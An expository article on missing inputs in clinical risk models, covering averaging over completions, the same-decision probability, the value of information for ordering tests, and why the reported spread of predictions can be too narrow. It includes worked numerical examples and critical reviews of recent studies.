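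With one missing yes-or-no test, the software could skip sampling and average the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, as the sum above does. This quickly becomes impractical with more missing inputs, because twenty yes-or-no inputs have more than a million possible completions, and a missing blood pressure could take any value in a range. Khosravi and colleagues proved that computing the exact average is NP-hard, even for a logistic risk model combined with one of the simplest input distributions in use. This means that no known method computes it efficiently in every case. Their proof relies on the known difficulty of computing the same-decision probability, which is the probability that the current decision would stay the same once the missing inputs were known. Sampling avoids the exact computation but introduces a small random error.

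### What a single filled-in value does to the risk

Suppose the treatment threshold is 10%. The choice of method then decides whether the patient gets treated.

| Handling of the missing test | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the most likely result, negative | 5% | Do not treat |
| Insert the mean, 0.2 | 9.3% | Do not treat |
| Average over completions | 16% | Treat |

The 9.3% comes from the logistic formula. A risk of 5% corresponds to a score of −2.94 and a risk of 60% to a score of 0.41, so a positive test adds 3.35. Entering 0.2 for the test adds a fifth of that, 0.67, which brings the score to −2.27 and the risk to 9.3%.

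If the doctor has to choose without the test, the counts for the 1,000 untested patients show that treating them is the right decision. A threshold of 10% means that treating nine people who do not have the condition does as much harm as treating one person who has it does good. Treating all 1,000 helps 160 people and needlessly treats 840. The harm to the 840 equals the benefit to about 93 of the 160, so treatment does more good than harm. The two single-value methods lead to the opposite choice because they predict 50 and 93 cases instead of 160.

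Khosravi and colleagues show that mean filling gives the same prediction as averaging over completions when the risk model is linear, meaning its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the inputs are independent of one another. With a logistic model, the two predictions differ even when the inputs are independent, because the model passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. Mean filling then understates the averaged prediction if every completion would give a risk below 50%, and overstates it if every completion would give one above 50%. Since most disease risks are well below 50%, mean filling will usually underestimate patients' risk.

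The size of the error from mean filling depends on how far apart the completions' predicted risks are. For the 60-year-old man with no recorded nausea history, mean filling gave almost the same risk as averaging would, because the logistic curve is nearly straight between his two possible risks, 37% and 51%. Between risks of 5% and 60%, the curve bends sharply, and the two methods differ by almost seven percentage points.

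Josse and colleagues give an example without a logistic curve. An input is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the outcome is on average the input's square. If the input is missing, the best prediction is the average of the squares, 1/3, but mean filling squares the average and gives 1/4. Filling the gap with a value predicted from the known inputs does not remove this error unless those inputs completely determine the missing one. This criticism applies to risk models built on complete records, but Josse and colleagues prove that a flexible enough model can learn to compensate if its developers fill the gaps in the training data with the same constant used for prediction.

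The benefit of averaging varies on real data. Khosravi and colleagues trained logistic models on five datasets, hid 20 to 80% of the inputs at random, and compared mean filling with their own method, which computes the averaged prediction exactly under a simplified distribution of the inputs. They used cross-entropy to measure how far each method moved the predictions from those made with complete data, so lower is better. On a census table with 80% of inputs hidden, averaging scored 46.6 and mean filling 52.6. With only 20% hidden, the difference was negligible (33.6 against 34.1). On DNA sequences, mean filling was slightly closer at higher levels of missingness (92.3 against 94.0 with 80% hidden), although averaging classified far more sequences correctly. The simplified distribution is a likely reason for the mixed result, since the accuracy of the averaged prediction depends on the accuracy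 of the conditionals used to compute it.

### What the spread measures

Even with a complete record, nobody knows for certain whether a patient has the condition. A missing test adds to that uncertainty, and the variance of the outcome splits neatly into the two parts. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0 and 100%. If p is the risk for one completion and p̄ is the averaged prediction, then

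p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of p(1 − p) + variance of p

For the patient with the missing test:

0.134 = 0.086 + 0.048

The total variance, 0.134, is 0.16 × 0.84. The variance due to the missing test is 0.048, the square of the spread, 0.22. The other 0.086 is the variance that would remain, on average, once the test was done, which is 0.2 × 0.24 for a positive result plus 0.8 × 0.0475 for a negative one. The test would remove about 36% of the variance. The rest remains because patients with identical complete records still have different outcomes. Splitting the total into these two parts uses the law of total variance, which is not specific to medicine. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) applies it to models that receive only part of the description of a system.

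The 0.086 is an average, and a particular result can make the outcome less certain. If the patient tests positive, the variance rises from 0.134 to 0.24, because 60% is closer to an even chance than 16% is. *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) describes the same effect for a disease that affects one person in a thousand. Before any test, the prediction is a confident "no". A suspicious result can push it toward 50%, which leaves the doctor less sure of the diagnosis even though the result is useful.

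### Why the spread is not an error bar

The 16% already accounts for the chances of a positive and a negative result on the missing test. A doctor may misread "16%, SD 22 points" as a margin of error, with the true risk between −6% and 38%. The negative limit is a sign that this reading is wrong, but the more serious mistake would be to raise the estimate to 38% to be safe. This would count the missing test twice and overstate the risk for the 1,000 patients, of whom 160 have the condition whatever the spread is.

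A second patient has a complete record and a risk of 16%. If the doctor has to decide today, both patients call for the same decision. Kyburg (2013) gives the general argument in *Higher Order Probabilities*. Someone who is unsure which of several probabilities is correct should act on their weighted mean, because acting on any other figure would mean accepting bets that are sure to lose on average.

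*Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013) compares an ordinary coin with one made by a crooked gambler. The gambler's coin is probably fair, but there is a 10% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time and a 10% chance that it lands tails 60% of the time. Both coins have a 50% probability of heads on a single toss, so a sensible person bets on them in the same way. However, new information about the gambler's coin could change that probability, while nothing anyone is likely to learn about the ordinary coin would.

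The spread therefore describes how the prediction could change if the missing values became known. As with the two men whose nausea risk was 41%, only the patient with the gap in her record can expect her prediction to change, to 5% or 60%. Pearl cites an example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A patient at a specialist clinic may have a 10% chance of stomach cancer simply because that is the rate among people referred there. The doctor would want to ask many questions before doing an endoscopy. Afterwards the figure may still be 10%, but the doctor can now act on it because further questions would not change it much.

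For one yes-or-no test, the clearest report is a sentence such as "The risk is 16% now, and the test would change it to 60% (one chance in five) or 5% (four chances in five)." The mean and SD alone don't show that only two results are possible. With many missing inputs, the results form a continuous range and need a summary. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, the COVID-19 study that drew five values for each gap, proposes showing clinicians the average together with the range. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a model that calculates the spread by formula, without random draws. The model measures the spread on the score scale, and converting the limits back into probabilities keeps them between 0 and 100%. For the patient with the missing test, this method gives a 90% interval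 from 2% to 63%, which includes both possible results but also many values that her risk could never take.

The spread also depends on which inputs the risk model has. If the developers had left out the blood test, the prediction would still be 16%, but the spread would be zero. If they had included a perfect test for the condition, every completion would give 0 or 100%, and the spread would be 37 points. Pearl reports the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's warning that a suitable choice of unknown facts can produce any spread around the same probability. A small spread means that the model's missing inputs make little difference to this patient's prediction. The outcome may still be uncertain, and the risk model may still be poor.

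### A trial on 359 women in Bern

Mühlemann, Stange and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators*, tested the approach with SCORE2, the European calculator of ten-year cardiovascular disease risk. They had complete data on 359 women aged 40 to 69 from a hospital gynecology department. For each woman, they hid total cholesterol, then HDL ("good") cholesterol as well, then blood pressure too. They estimated the hidden values from her age and body mass index, using data on the other 358 women, and compared the resulting risk with her actual SCORE2 risk.

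Three of the methods reported a single risk. One filled in the overall means, another filled in the means expected for the woman's age and body mass index, and the third drew completions with chained equations and reported the average prediction. The other two methods kept the whole set of risks. One drew completions from a joint normal model after transforming each input to follow a bell curve, and the other used chained equations.

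The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole predicted distribution with the true value and is better when lower. For a single predicted value, it is the distance from the true value, here in percentage points of risk. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability that a woman's risk exceeds 5% and the truth, which is 1 if her risk does exceed 5% and 0 if it does not.

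| Method | CRPS, total cholesterol hidden | CRPS, all three hidden | Brier score, all three hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall means | 0.145 | 0.547 | 0.045 |
| Means given age and body mass index | 0.142 | 0.483 | 0.047 |
| Chained equations, averaged | 0.153 | 0.526 | 0.039 |
| Joint normal, all risks kept | 0.100 | 0.352 | 0.033 |
| Chained equations, all risks kept | 0.101 | 0.346 | 0.031 |

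Keeping the whole distribution gave clearly better scores, but not because it produced better guesses about the women. Both versions of chained equations draw values in the same way, but one then discards the variation. For a bell-shaped distribution, reporting the whole distribution instead of only its center lowers the expected CRPS by 29%. The joint normal model's CRPS was 27% lower than that of the means given age and body mass index, which suggests that its spread was about the right width. The CRPS also puts the averaged prediction at a slight disadvantage, because the median is the single value that minimizes the average distance, and the mean of these skewed risks differs from the median.

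In practice, sampling helped identify high-risk women. Of the 359 women, 26 had an actual SCORE2 risk above 5%. With all three measurements hidden, inserting the overall means identified 10 of them with no false alarms, and the averaged prediction identified 14 with two false alarms. Mühlemann and colleagues then used the spread directly, flagging a woman if at least 5% of her chained-equation completions gave a risk above 5%. This identified 25 of the 26, with 25 false alarms. Raising the cut-off to 10% of completions identified 22, with 15 false alarms. They favor a low cut-off because a flag leads only to a blood sample.

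The averaged prediction missed 12 of these women, but this isn't a failure, because it estimates the average risk of all women with the same known values, and some of them are bound to be above that average. One of the study's invented patients, a 60-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 150, has a full SCORE2 risk of 11.2%. Her averaged prediction was 7.7%, because most women of her age and weight have lower blood pressure, but 95% of the joint normal model's completions gave her a risk above 5%. For another invented patient, a 65-year-old non-smoker with a body mass index of 37, inserting the overall means happened to come closest, at 4.0% against a true 4.3%, because the methods that used her weight predicted high blood pressure and hers was 110.

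The trial tests only part of the process that turns a record into a risk. The researchers hid the values, so the gaps carried no information about the women. They also scored the predictions against SCORE2's output instead of later heart attacks and strokes, so an error in SCORE2 would not show up. The results are good evidence that simple conditionals, learned from a few hundred patients, can produce an informative spread when the gaps carry no information about the patients and the patients all come from one clinic.

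## When should the system ask for the test instead of guessing?

A doctor whose patient has a missing blood test can treat now, do nothing, or order the test and decide afterwards. The averaged prediction is enough to choose between treating and not treating today, but deciding whether to order the test first requires knowing how the predictions for the individual sampled results fall around the treatment threshold.

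### What the missing test is worth

The patient from the last section has a risk of 60% if her test is positive (one chance in five) and 5% if it is negative, which averages to 16%. At her threshold of 10%, treating a sick patient gains 9 units if treating a healthy one costs 1 and no treatment counts as 0. At a risk of p, treatment then gains on average

9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1

The benefit of treating is linear in the prediction, so averaging it over the completions gives the same answer as calculating it from the average prediction. Treating her now yields 10 × 0.16 − 1 = 0.6 units, however much the predictions vary across completions.

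If the doctor tests first, the decision can depend on the result. After a positive test, treatment yields 5 units. After a negative one, treatment would lose 0.5, so the doctor does not treat and the yield is 0. The average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.0, which is 0.4 units more than treating everyone without testing. Decision theorists call this difference the value of information. The doctor should order the test if its expense, discomfort and delay together amount to less than 0.4 units, which is 40% of the harm of treating one healthy person. Among 1,000 such patients, testing spares 760 healthy people a needless treatment and leaves 40 sick people untreated.

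The software can calculate this from completions it has already drawn:

value = mean of max(0, 10p − 1) − max(0, 10p̄ − 1)

If several inputs are missing, this formula gives the value of learning all of them, which is an upper limit on the value of any single test. To estimate the value of one test, the software draws a result for it, averages the risk over the other missing inputs given that result, records the best decision, and repeats. With 100 draws of the test result and 100 draws of the other inputs for each result, this takes 10,000 runs of the risk model per candidate test.

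### The same-decision probability

Doctors often cannot put numbers on benefits and harms. The same-decision probability needs only a threshold. Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi proposed it in 2010 for decisions based on unreliable sensors. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, define it as the probability that the present decision would stand once the missing values were known. If the present decision is to treat, and the threshold is T, it is

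Σ [P(Y = 1 | x_k, x_m) ≥ T] × P(x_m | x_k)

The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If the current decision is not to treat, the sum counts the completions with predictions below the threshold instead. The software calculates the share of completions that lead to the same decision as the averaged prediction.

The patient's same-decision probability is 0.2, because treatment is right only if the test is positive. The doctor would therefore probably reverse the decision to treat after seeing the result. Treating her is still the best decision available today, because the rare positive result matters much more than the common negative one.

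Here she is next to two invented patients, B and C, who also have an averaged prediction of 16%.

| Patient | Chance of a positive test | Risk if positive | Risk if negative | Spread (SD) | Same-decision probability | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 20% | 60% | 5% | 22 points | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 20% | 32% | 12% | 8 points | 1 | 0 |
| C | 80% | 18% | 8% | 4 points | 0.8 | 0.04 |

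Patient B's spread of predicted risks is twice as wide as patient C's, but testing patient B would not change the decision, because either result leads to treatment. The size of the spread matters only if the spread crosses the treatment threshold.

Chen and colleagues use the same-decision probability, the chance that further readings would leave the decision unchanged, to decide when to stop gathering information. In one example, an alarm goes off when the probability of an intruder reaches 55%, and the system has four sensors of differing reliability. Positive readings from the two weakest sensors put the probability of an intruder at 60%, with a same-decision probability of 53%. Positive readings from the two strongest put it at 74%, and no readings from the weak sensors could lower it below 55%, so the same-decision probability is 100%. Being further from the threshold does not always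 mean a higher same-decision probability. With different sensors and a threshold of 50%, a probability of 77.5% had a same-decision probability of 78%, while a probability of 59.9% had one of 100%.

The figure also depends on the threshold, a relationship Renooij (2018) analyzed in *Same-Decision Probability*. In the running example, it is 0.2 at any threshold from 5% to 16% and 0.8 at any threshold between 16% and 60%, because the present decision switches from treating to not treating while the possible results stay the same. Two doctors with thresholds of 15% and 17% would therefore get 0.2 and 0.8 for the same patient.

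The same-decision probability also does not reflect how much a changed decision matters. Chen and colleagues describe two possible investments. In both, the best choice for now is to leave the money in the bank and earn $500,000, and learning two unknown facts first would raise the expected gain to $1.18 million. The same-decision probability is 60% for one investment and 99% for the other, where the increase comes from a 1% chance of an expected profit of $68.5 million. They suggest that a cautious investor might not pay for the facts at 99%, but concede that an investor whose figures already allowed for risk would. Similarly, a scan that rarely finds anything can be worth ordering if it occasionally finds a treatable cancer.

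### Using it to choose a test

If the doctor decides to gather more information, Chen and colleagues propose ordering the test that leads, on average, to the highest same-decision probability, which is the probability that the remaining tests would not change the decision. In their example, an alarm system has two sensors, the probability of an intruder starts at 50%, and the alarm threshold is 80%. Sensor 2 provides more information about the intruder (0.53 bits against 0.28), but it sometimes gives an unclear reading, after which the decision has an even chance of changing. They choose sensor 1 because reading it raises the expected same-decision probability from 0.595 to 0.905, while reading sensor 2 raises it only to 0.805.

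The value of information favors sensor 2 instead. A threshold of 80% implies that a false alarm does four times as much harm as a correct alarm does good. A positive reading from sensor 1 brings the probability to exactly 80%, where sounding the alarm gains nothing on average, so sensor 1 alone makes the decision more stable but is worth zero. Sensor 2 is worth 0.275 times the benefit of a correct alarm, and adding sensor 1 gains another 0.005. A hospital that can estimate benefit and harm, even roughly, should choose tests by their value and use the same-decision probability to report how firm the decision is.

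### Why exact computation is hard

The same-decision probability, like the averaged prediction, is a sum over every possible completion of the missing inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that computing it is NP-hard even when the findings are independent given the diagnosis. Computing it for general Bayesian networks is even harder.

Their proof uses the old puzzle of whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They build a disease model with one yes-or-no finding for each number. A "yes" adds that number to the patient's score and a "no" subtracts it. An equal split exists only if some combination of findings adds up to exactly zero, and the same-decision probability can be used to tell whether one does. Any method that always computed this probability quickly would also solve the puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that in every case.

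Many real cases are easier. Chen and colleagues' algorithm works through the findings one at a time and skips a whole group of combinations once the remaining findings can no longer move the score across the threshold. On a network with 1.6 million combinations, it took 0.18 seconds, compared with 643 seconds for checking every combination. It handled 1.6 billion combinations in 16 seconds. Sampling also works if an approximate answer is enough. With 100 completions, the estimate for the running example would typically be within 0.04 of the true 0.2.

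### Hard confidence

*Missing Value Uncertainty* (Burnett, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same question for neural networks that classify images. It defines hard confidence as the share of completions that lead to the most common decision. Soft confidence is the probability of the most likely class, averaged over the completions, and measures how likely the answer is to be correct.

In the main version, each completion counts as a vote for its more probable class, so the threshold is 50%. An appendix allows one kind of error to count more than the other, and treating a missed treatment as nine times as bad as an unnecessary one gives the patient's threshold of 10%. With that threshold, 80% of her completions count against treatment, so the hard confidence is 0.8 in favor of not treating. The current decision is to treat, and its same-decision probability is 0.2.

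Burnett and colleagues describe hard confidence as the probability that the prediction will not change once the missing values are known. That is true only when the current decision is also the most common one across the completions. If a screen showed "treat" with a hard confidence of 80% for this patient, the doctor would think the decision was firm, even though there is an 80% chance that the test would reverse it. Following the majority vote would mean not treating her, which gives up 0.6 units. At a threshold of 50%, both measures are 0.8, because the averaged prediction and most completions classify her as healthy.

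Darwiche and Choi formalized this kind of uncertainty 16 years before Burnett and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues computed it and used it to decide whether to collect missing values. *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) presents the same-decision probability as an answer to the "stopping problem" of whether to collect more evidence or commit. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) calculates a same-decision probability of 83.88% for a decision in a small diagnostic network. Burnett and colleagues cite none of this work, and their claim that, to their knowledge, no prior work had "formalized, estimated, or evaluated" this uncertainty to help decide whether to collect missing values is too strong. Their new contributions are a fast estimator for large neural networks and a way to check on data whether the stated confidence is right.

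### Estimating it without drawing completions

Completing an image takes a large generative model a long time. Burnett and colleagues' direct estimator avoids this step when making predictions. They train it in two stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on complete images.
2. Hide parts of those images and train a second network to predict, from the visible part, the distribution of the probabilities that the first network gives for the whole image.

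The second network learns from many examples how widely the full-image answer varies when this much of the image is visible, without ever seeing a filled-in image. Burnett and colleagues prove that, with perfect training and no limit on the shape of the distribution, the network would recover the true distribution.

Their experiments use a smooth distribution called a Dirichlet, which suits a record with many gaps better than one with a single yes-or-no gap. The patient's risk can only be 5% or 60%, and only 20% of her completions are above the 10% threshold. A Dirichlet with the same mean and SD has about 40% of its area above the threshold, which would double her same-decision probability.

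To check the model's confidence, Burnett and colleagues introduce the missing value calibration error. They take complete images, hide parts of them, and sort the cases into ten groups by hard confidence. Within each group, they compare the average hard confidence with the share of predictions that stayed the same when the whole image became visible. The error is the average gap, weighted by group size. If a group's average hard confidence is 80%, about 80% of its predictions should stay the same.

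However, Burnett and colleagues take the prediction on the partial image from the averaged probabilities and the confidence from the majority vote. For patients like the running example, at her threshold of 10%, a flawless model would have a hard confidence of 0.8, but 20% of its decisions would stay the same once the missing input was known, an error of 0.6. The same-decision probability would avoid this mismatch. Their score also doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct, so Burnett and colleagues recommend reporting it with accuracy and ordinary calibration.

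The first test of the score used simulated data with two related inputs, one of them missing. Completions drawn from the correct learned conditional distribution had an error of 0.007. Cutting the variance of the draws to a quarter raised the error to 0.049.

The main test used photographs of celebrities' faces with the top or bottom half hidden. The task was to predict whether the person had blond hair, wore glasses or was smiling. One method filled the hidden half with the average image and assumed a fixed spread. Another sampled completions of the hidden half from a diffusion model. The table gives the results for hair and smiles, averaged over the top-hidden and bottom-hidden cases.

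| Method | Seconds per image | Accuracy, blond hair | Calibration error, blond hair | Accuracy, smiling | Calibration error, smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | 0.5 | 89.4% | 0.058 | 70.5% | 0.234 |
| Diffusion, 3 completions | 547 | 92.4% | 0.021 | 85.6% | 0.056 |
| Diffusion, 30 completions | 5,465 | 93.2% | 0.006 | 86.4% | 0.016 |
| Direct estimator | 0.9 | 93.0% | 0.029 | 77.1% | 0.071 |

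Generating 30 completions by diffusion gave the best confidence estimates but took an hour and a half per image, about 6,000 times as long as the direct estimator. For hair, rescaling the spread on separate validation images brought the direct estimator's error down to 0.006. For smiles, its error was four times that of 30 completions, and rescaling hardly helped. Burnett and colleagues call the direct estimator's error comparable to that of diffusion, which is fair for hair but not for smiles. With the mouth hidden, the direct estimator was right 61% of the time and diffusion 81%. Glasses were easy for every method.

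On three other image collections, they hid about half of each picture at random and left out the diffusion model because it was too slow. The direct estimator had a lower calibration error than a classifier trained on partly hidden images and given a rule-of-thumb spread, both on everyday photographs (0.046 against 0.080) and on maps from a video game (0.020 against 0.081). On handwritten digits, its calibration error was much higher than the classifier's (0.074 against 0.003), and it was less accurate. The estimator also did worse in some tests where the pattern of gaps differed from the one in training.

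None of these data were medical. A hospital would also have to find complete records to train on, and Burnett and colleagues say their method does not yet cover cases such as a doctor working from a patient's first laboratory results. When a record is missing only a few numbers, drawing a thousand completions from a joint normal model takes very little computing, so the direct estimator is needed mainly for scans and other large inputs.

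### Systems that choose the next medical test

Medical research on choosing tests mostly ranks them by information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the diagnosis. This can favor a test that can't change the treatment. In the table of three patients, patient B's test has an information gain of 0.030 bits and patient C's has 0.010, but only C's test can change the treatment.

Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, use a language model instead of learned conditional distributions. For each test the patient has not had, the model proposes several plausible results and estimates the probability of disease given each one. The system recommends the test expected to shift the current probability most, the clinician enters the actual result, and the cycle repeats. In an example from their hepatitis C data,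 the liver enzyme AST initially had the highest expected shift, 0.316. Once its result was known, no other test had an expected shift above 0.03.

The system was tested with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on a total of about 1,000 patients, using data on kidney disease, hepatitis C and diabetes, and could order up to three tests per patient. On hepatitis C and diabetes, it was more accurate than the model was when it picked tests by itself or was given every result. Adding a stopping rule reduced the number of tests further, to an average of between 1.0 and 2.7 with GPT-4o, depending on the disease and how strict the rule was. Three clinicians and two senior medical students judged 94.5% of the system's steps reasonable.

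The stopping rule is weaker than Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues describe. They write that when the system stops, no further result would alter the prediction, but the rule uses only the average shift. At its strictest, the rule continues testing only if the expected shift is equivalent to moving 70% of the way from the current probability to 50%. For the patient at 16%, that means a move to 40%. Her blood test falls just short of this on average, so the system would stop, even though one result in five would take her to 60%. Computing the same-decision probability would catch this case. The proposed results also don't faithfully reflect what is likely for the individual patient, because the prompts ask the model to imagine results both with and without the disease to keep them varied.

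Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, estimates each test's information gain by sampling possible results from a conditional distribution learned from patient records, then subtracts a penalty for the test's price. The system orders the highest-scoring test and stops when no score is positive or the budget runs out. On 202,971 admissions from the hospital database MIMIC-IV, with 21 possible conditions and 2026 Medicare prices, a system with a $30 budget spent 6.6% of the cost of the full set of tests. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms and is 1 for a perfect system, averaged 0.18 across the conditions, which is too low for a doctor to rely on. Bingham also derives a limit on how far such a system can fall short of the best possible one, but this limit is impossible to compute for the hospital data. On 4,000 small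 problems with known solutions, the loss from choosing one test at a time was close to zero.

Choosing one test at a time can fail when tests are useful only together. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of two findings that are uninformative separately but together determine the answer. *Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies* (2026) therefore uses reinforcement learning to plan sequences of measurements. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) trains a separate policy to decide when a model that reads images and text should request another kind of examination. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) chooses among panels, such as gene activity or tissue slides, and keeps the risk model fixed so that any difference in accuracy comes from the choice of tests.

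Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning*, plan backward from the last test without sampling the missing values. Their method learns from past records whether one more test would reduce the prediction error by more than it costs. Since doctors order tests partly based on earlier results, the method corrects for which patients got which tests, assuming that those decisions depended only on what was in the record.

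One team applied a test-ordering method to 743 men with a raised prostate-specific antigen level or an abnormal examination, 151 of whom had a significant cancer. Every man had a basic risk score, a blood test and a urine test, and the team hid some results to imitate ordinary practice. In the 222 men held out to evaluate the method, it ordered 1.4 tests per man instead of two. Testing costs fell by a fifth, and the prediction error was almost the same as when everyone had both tests (0.3925 against 0.3924). At a cut-off meant to catch 90% of the significant cancers, 59.5% of the men without one could have avoided a biopsy, against 61.6% with both tests for everyone. That difference could be due to chance, because only about 45 of the 222 men had a significant cancer.

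## Why can the spread be too narrow?

The same-decision probability and the value of a test both depend on how much the predictions vary across completions. If the completions are too similar, the software reports a firm decision to a doctor who should have ordered the test. This can happen even when a result is missing for a harmless reason, such as a broken analyzer.

### Too few draws

The patient with the missing blood test has a one-in-five chance of a positive result. If the software draws only five completions, the number of positive results among them varies a lot by luck.

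| Positive tests in five draws | Chance | Average shown | Spread shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 5% | 0 |
| 1 | 41% | 16% | 22 points |
| 2 | 20% | 27% | 27 points |
| 3 or more | 6% | 38% or more | 27 points or less |

The top row is the dangerous case, and it has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of occurring. The doctor then sees a risk of 5%, no spread and a same-decision probability of 100%, and withholds a treatment that the correct average risk of 16% would justify.

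The typical error of the average is the spread divided by the square root of the number of draws. With a spread of 22 points, the error is about 10 points for five draws and about 2 points for 100. Rare results can be missed even with 100 draws. A result with a probability of 2% is absent from 13% of sets that size, and it takes about 150 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a record with a few missing numbers, 150 draws take very little computation.

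A range based on only a few draws can also be too narrow. The COVID-19 study that drew five values per gap proposed showing doctors the average and range of the resulting risks. If the draws come from the correct distribution and the possible risks vary continuously, the risk calculated from the patient's true record is equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest among the six risks. It therefore falls outside the range of the five draws one time in three. With 100 draws, this happens about 2% of the time.

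Hossain and Milani found that the calibration of imputed values stopped improving after about five runs of an imputation method, or about 20 samples from one trained model (50 to 70 for the diffusion model TabCSDI). They averaged calibration over every hidden entry in a table, however, so five draws can still be too few for individual patients, such as the one in three whose draws all came out negative.

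Researchers who work with images have a better reason to take few draws, because each draw takes a lot of computation. *Volumetric Latent Diffusion for Brain Tumour Segmentation with Missing Modalities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model to outline brain tumors when some of the four usual types of magnetic resonance image (MRI), called sequences, are missing. With all four present, the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.834 with one draw to 0.955 with the average of five. From five to twelve draws, it varied between 0.912 and 0.955. Five draws are therefore enough for a good average outline, but too few for the paper's map of where the draws disagree, because tissue that belongs to the tumor in one out of five plausible outlines will be absent from all five draws about a third of the time.

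Generating more draws is becoming practical. In *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis*, Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) generated 400 synthetic images per test case in 42 seconds. They used ten denoising steps per image, compared with the 200 steps used by Nguyen and colleagues.

### One fixed value

Filling each missing value with a single number gives a prediction with no spread, however much is missing. Mean filling gives the patient with the missing test a risk of 9.3%, and it would give an equally exact-looking figure if her blood pressure, cholesterol and weight were missing too. Repeating the fill produces the same record every time. Mean filling also pulls predictions toward the average, so a clinic that recorded less would see predictions that vary less between patients.

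Neural networks that accept incomplete inputs and return one answer have the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues compared their model with three such networks. The best, UniME, had an overlap of 0.93 with the expert's outline when it received all four sequences and 0.33 when it received only the contrast-enhanced one. It returned a single outline in both cases, and a surgeon could not tell from the outline alone which case it came from.

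A confidence score does not correct this if the software calculates it from the filled-in record, because the software then treats the filled-in value as a measurement. Kubillus and Obermeier (2026) argue in *Missing Something?* that current confidence scores are overconfident for this reason, and they propose a score that accounts for missing values. On four datasets, their score was better calibrated than competing methods and remained robust as the share of missing data varied, without lowering accuracy.

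### Draws that are too alike

If the imputation method produces common values too often, software can understate the spread however many completions it draws. Suppose the learned conditional for the missing blood test gave a positive result 5% of the time instead of 20%. The averaged prediction would be 7.8%, below the treatment threshold, with a spread of 12 points. The software would report a 95% chance that the decision not to treat would stand, when the real chance is 80%.

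Deep generative models are prone to producing too narrow a spread. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) summarizes the evidence for three families. Adversarial networks suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator keeps producing a few kinds of output. Normalizing flows, which turn random noise into data through reversible steps, are often overconfident. Diffusion models produce excellent samples but have also understated the true uncertainty.

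In their comparison of imputation methods on five tables, Hossain and Milani measured how well the stated uncertainty of six methods matched reality. They calculated intervals at confidence levels from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points and counted how many hidden values the intervals at each level contained. If the 90% intervals contain only 60% of the values, the gap at that level is 30 points. The calibration error is the average gap over all levels.

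The table lists the methods roughly from best to worst calibrated. The error columns give the average distance, in SDs, between true and imputed values for values missing completely at random.

| Method | Error, energy table | Error, housing table | Width of the intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained equations | 0.54 | 0.78 | About right |
| MIWAE | 0.43 | 0.41 | About right on most tables |
| TabCSDI | 0.96 | not run | Good on wine; on energy, too narrow for easy columns and too wide for hard ones |
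| OT-Impute | 0.55 | 0.57 | Too narrow in some places, too wide in others |
| GAIN | 0.80 | 0.65 | Too wide |
| SoftImpute | 0.48 | 0.47 | Much too narrow |

SoftImpute was the second most accurate method on both tables and the worst calibrated. It assumes that a few patterns explain the whole table and rebuilds the missing values from them, which gives nearly the same answer every time. The only variation between runs comes from shortcuts in the arithmetic, and Hossain and Milani had to use this variation as the method's spread. Chained equations add realistic noise to each value, which reduces accuracy, as in van Buuren's simulation.

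One method can be more accurate than another and still be worse calibrated. Suppose one method's guesses for a missing blood pressure typically miss by 8 points, but its draws vary by only 2, while a second method's guesses typically miss by 12 and its draws vary by 12. The first method is more accurate, but its 90% intervals contain the true value only 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the second. The second method is the better choice for computing a same-decision probability.

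GAIN's intervals came out too wide, although one would expect an adversarial network to suffer mode collapse and produce narrow ones. A method's family therefore doesn't always predict its faults. Hossain and Milani also built a version of GAIN that estimates a variance for each value. It was better calibrated on the cancer table but noisy on the housing table.

The good result for chained equations may not carry over to a clinic that stores one fixed set of regressions. Hossain and Milani got their spread from five separate runs, each of which fit the regressions again, and a fixed set leaves out the variation between runs. This omission hardly matters with a large development dataset, but it could matter a lot with a small one.

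### A risk model built on too few patients

The same omission affects the risk model. Every completion goes through one formula with fixed coefficients, so the spread does not reflect uncertainty about them. For a patient with a complete record, the spread is zero even if the developers fitted the model to only a handful of patients.

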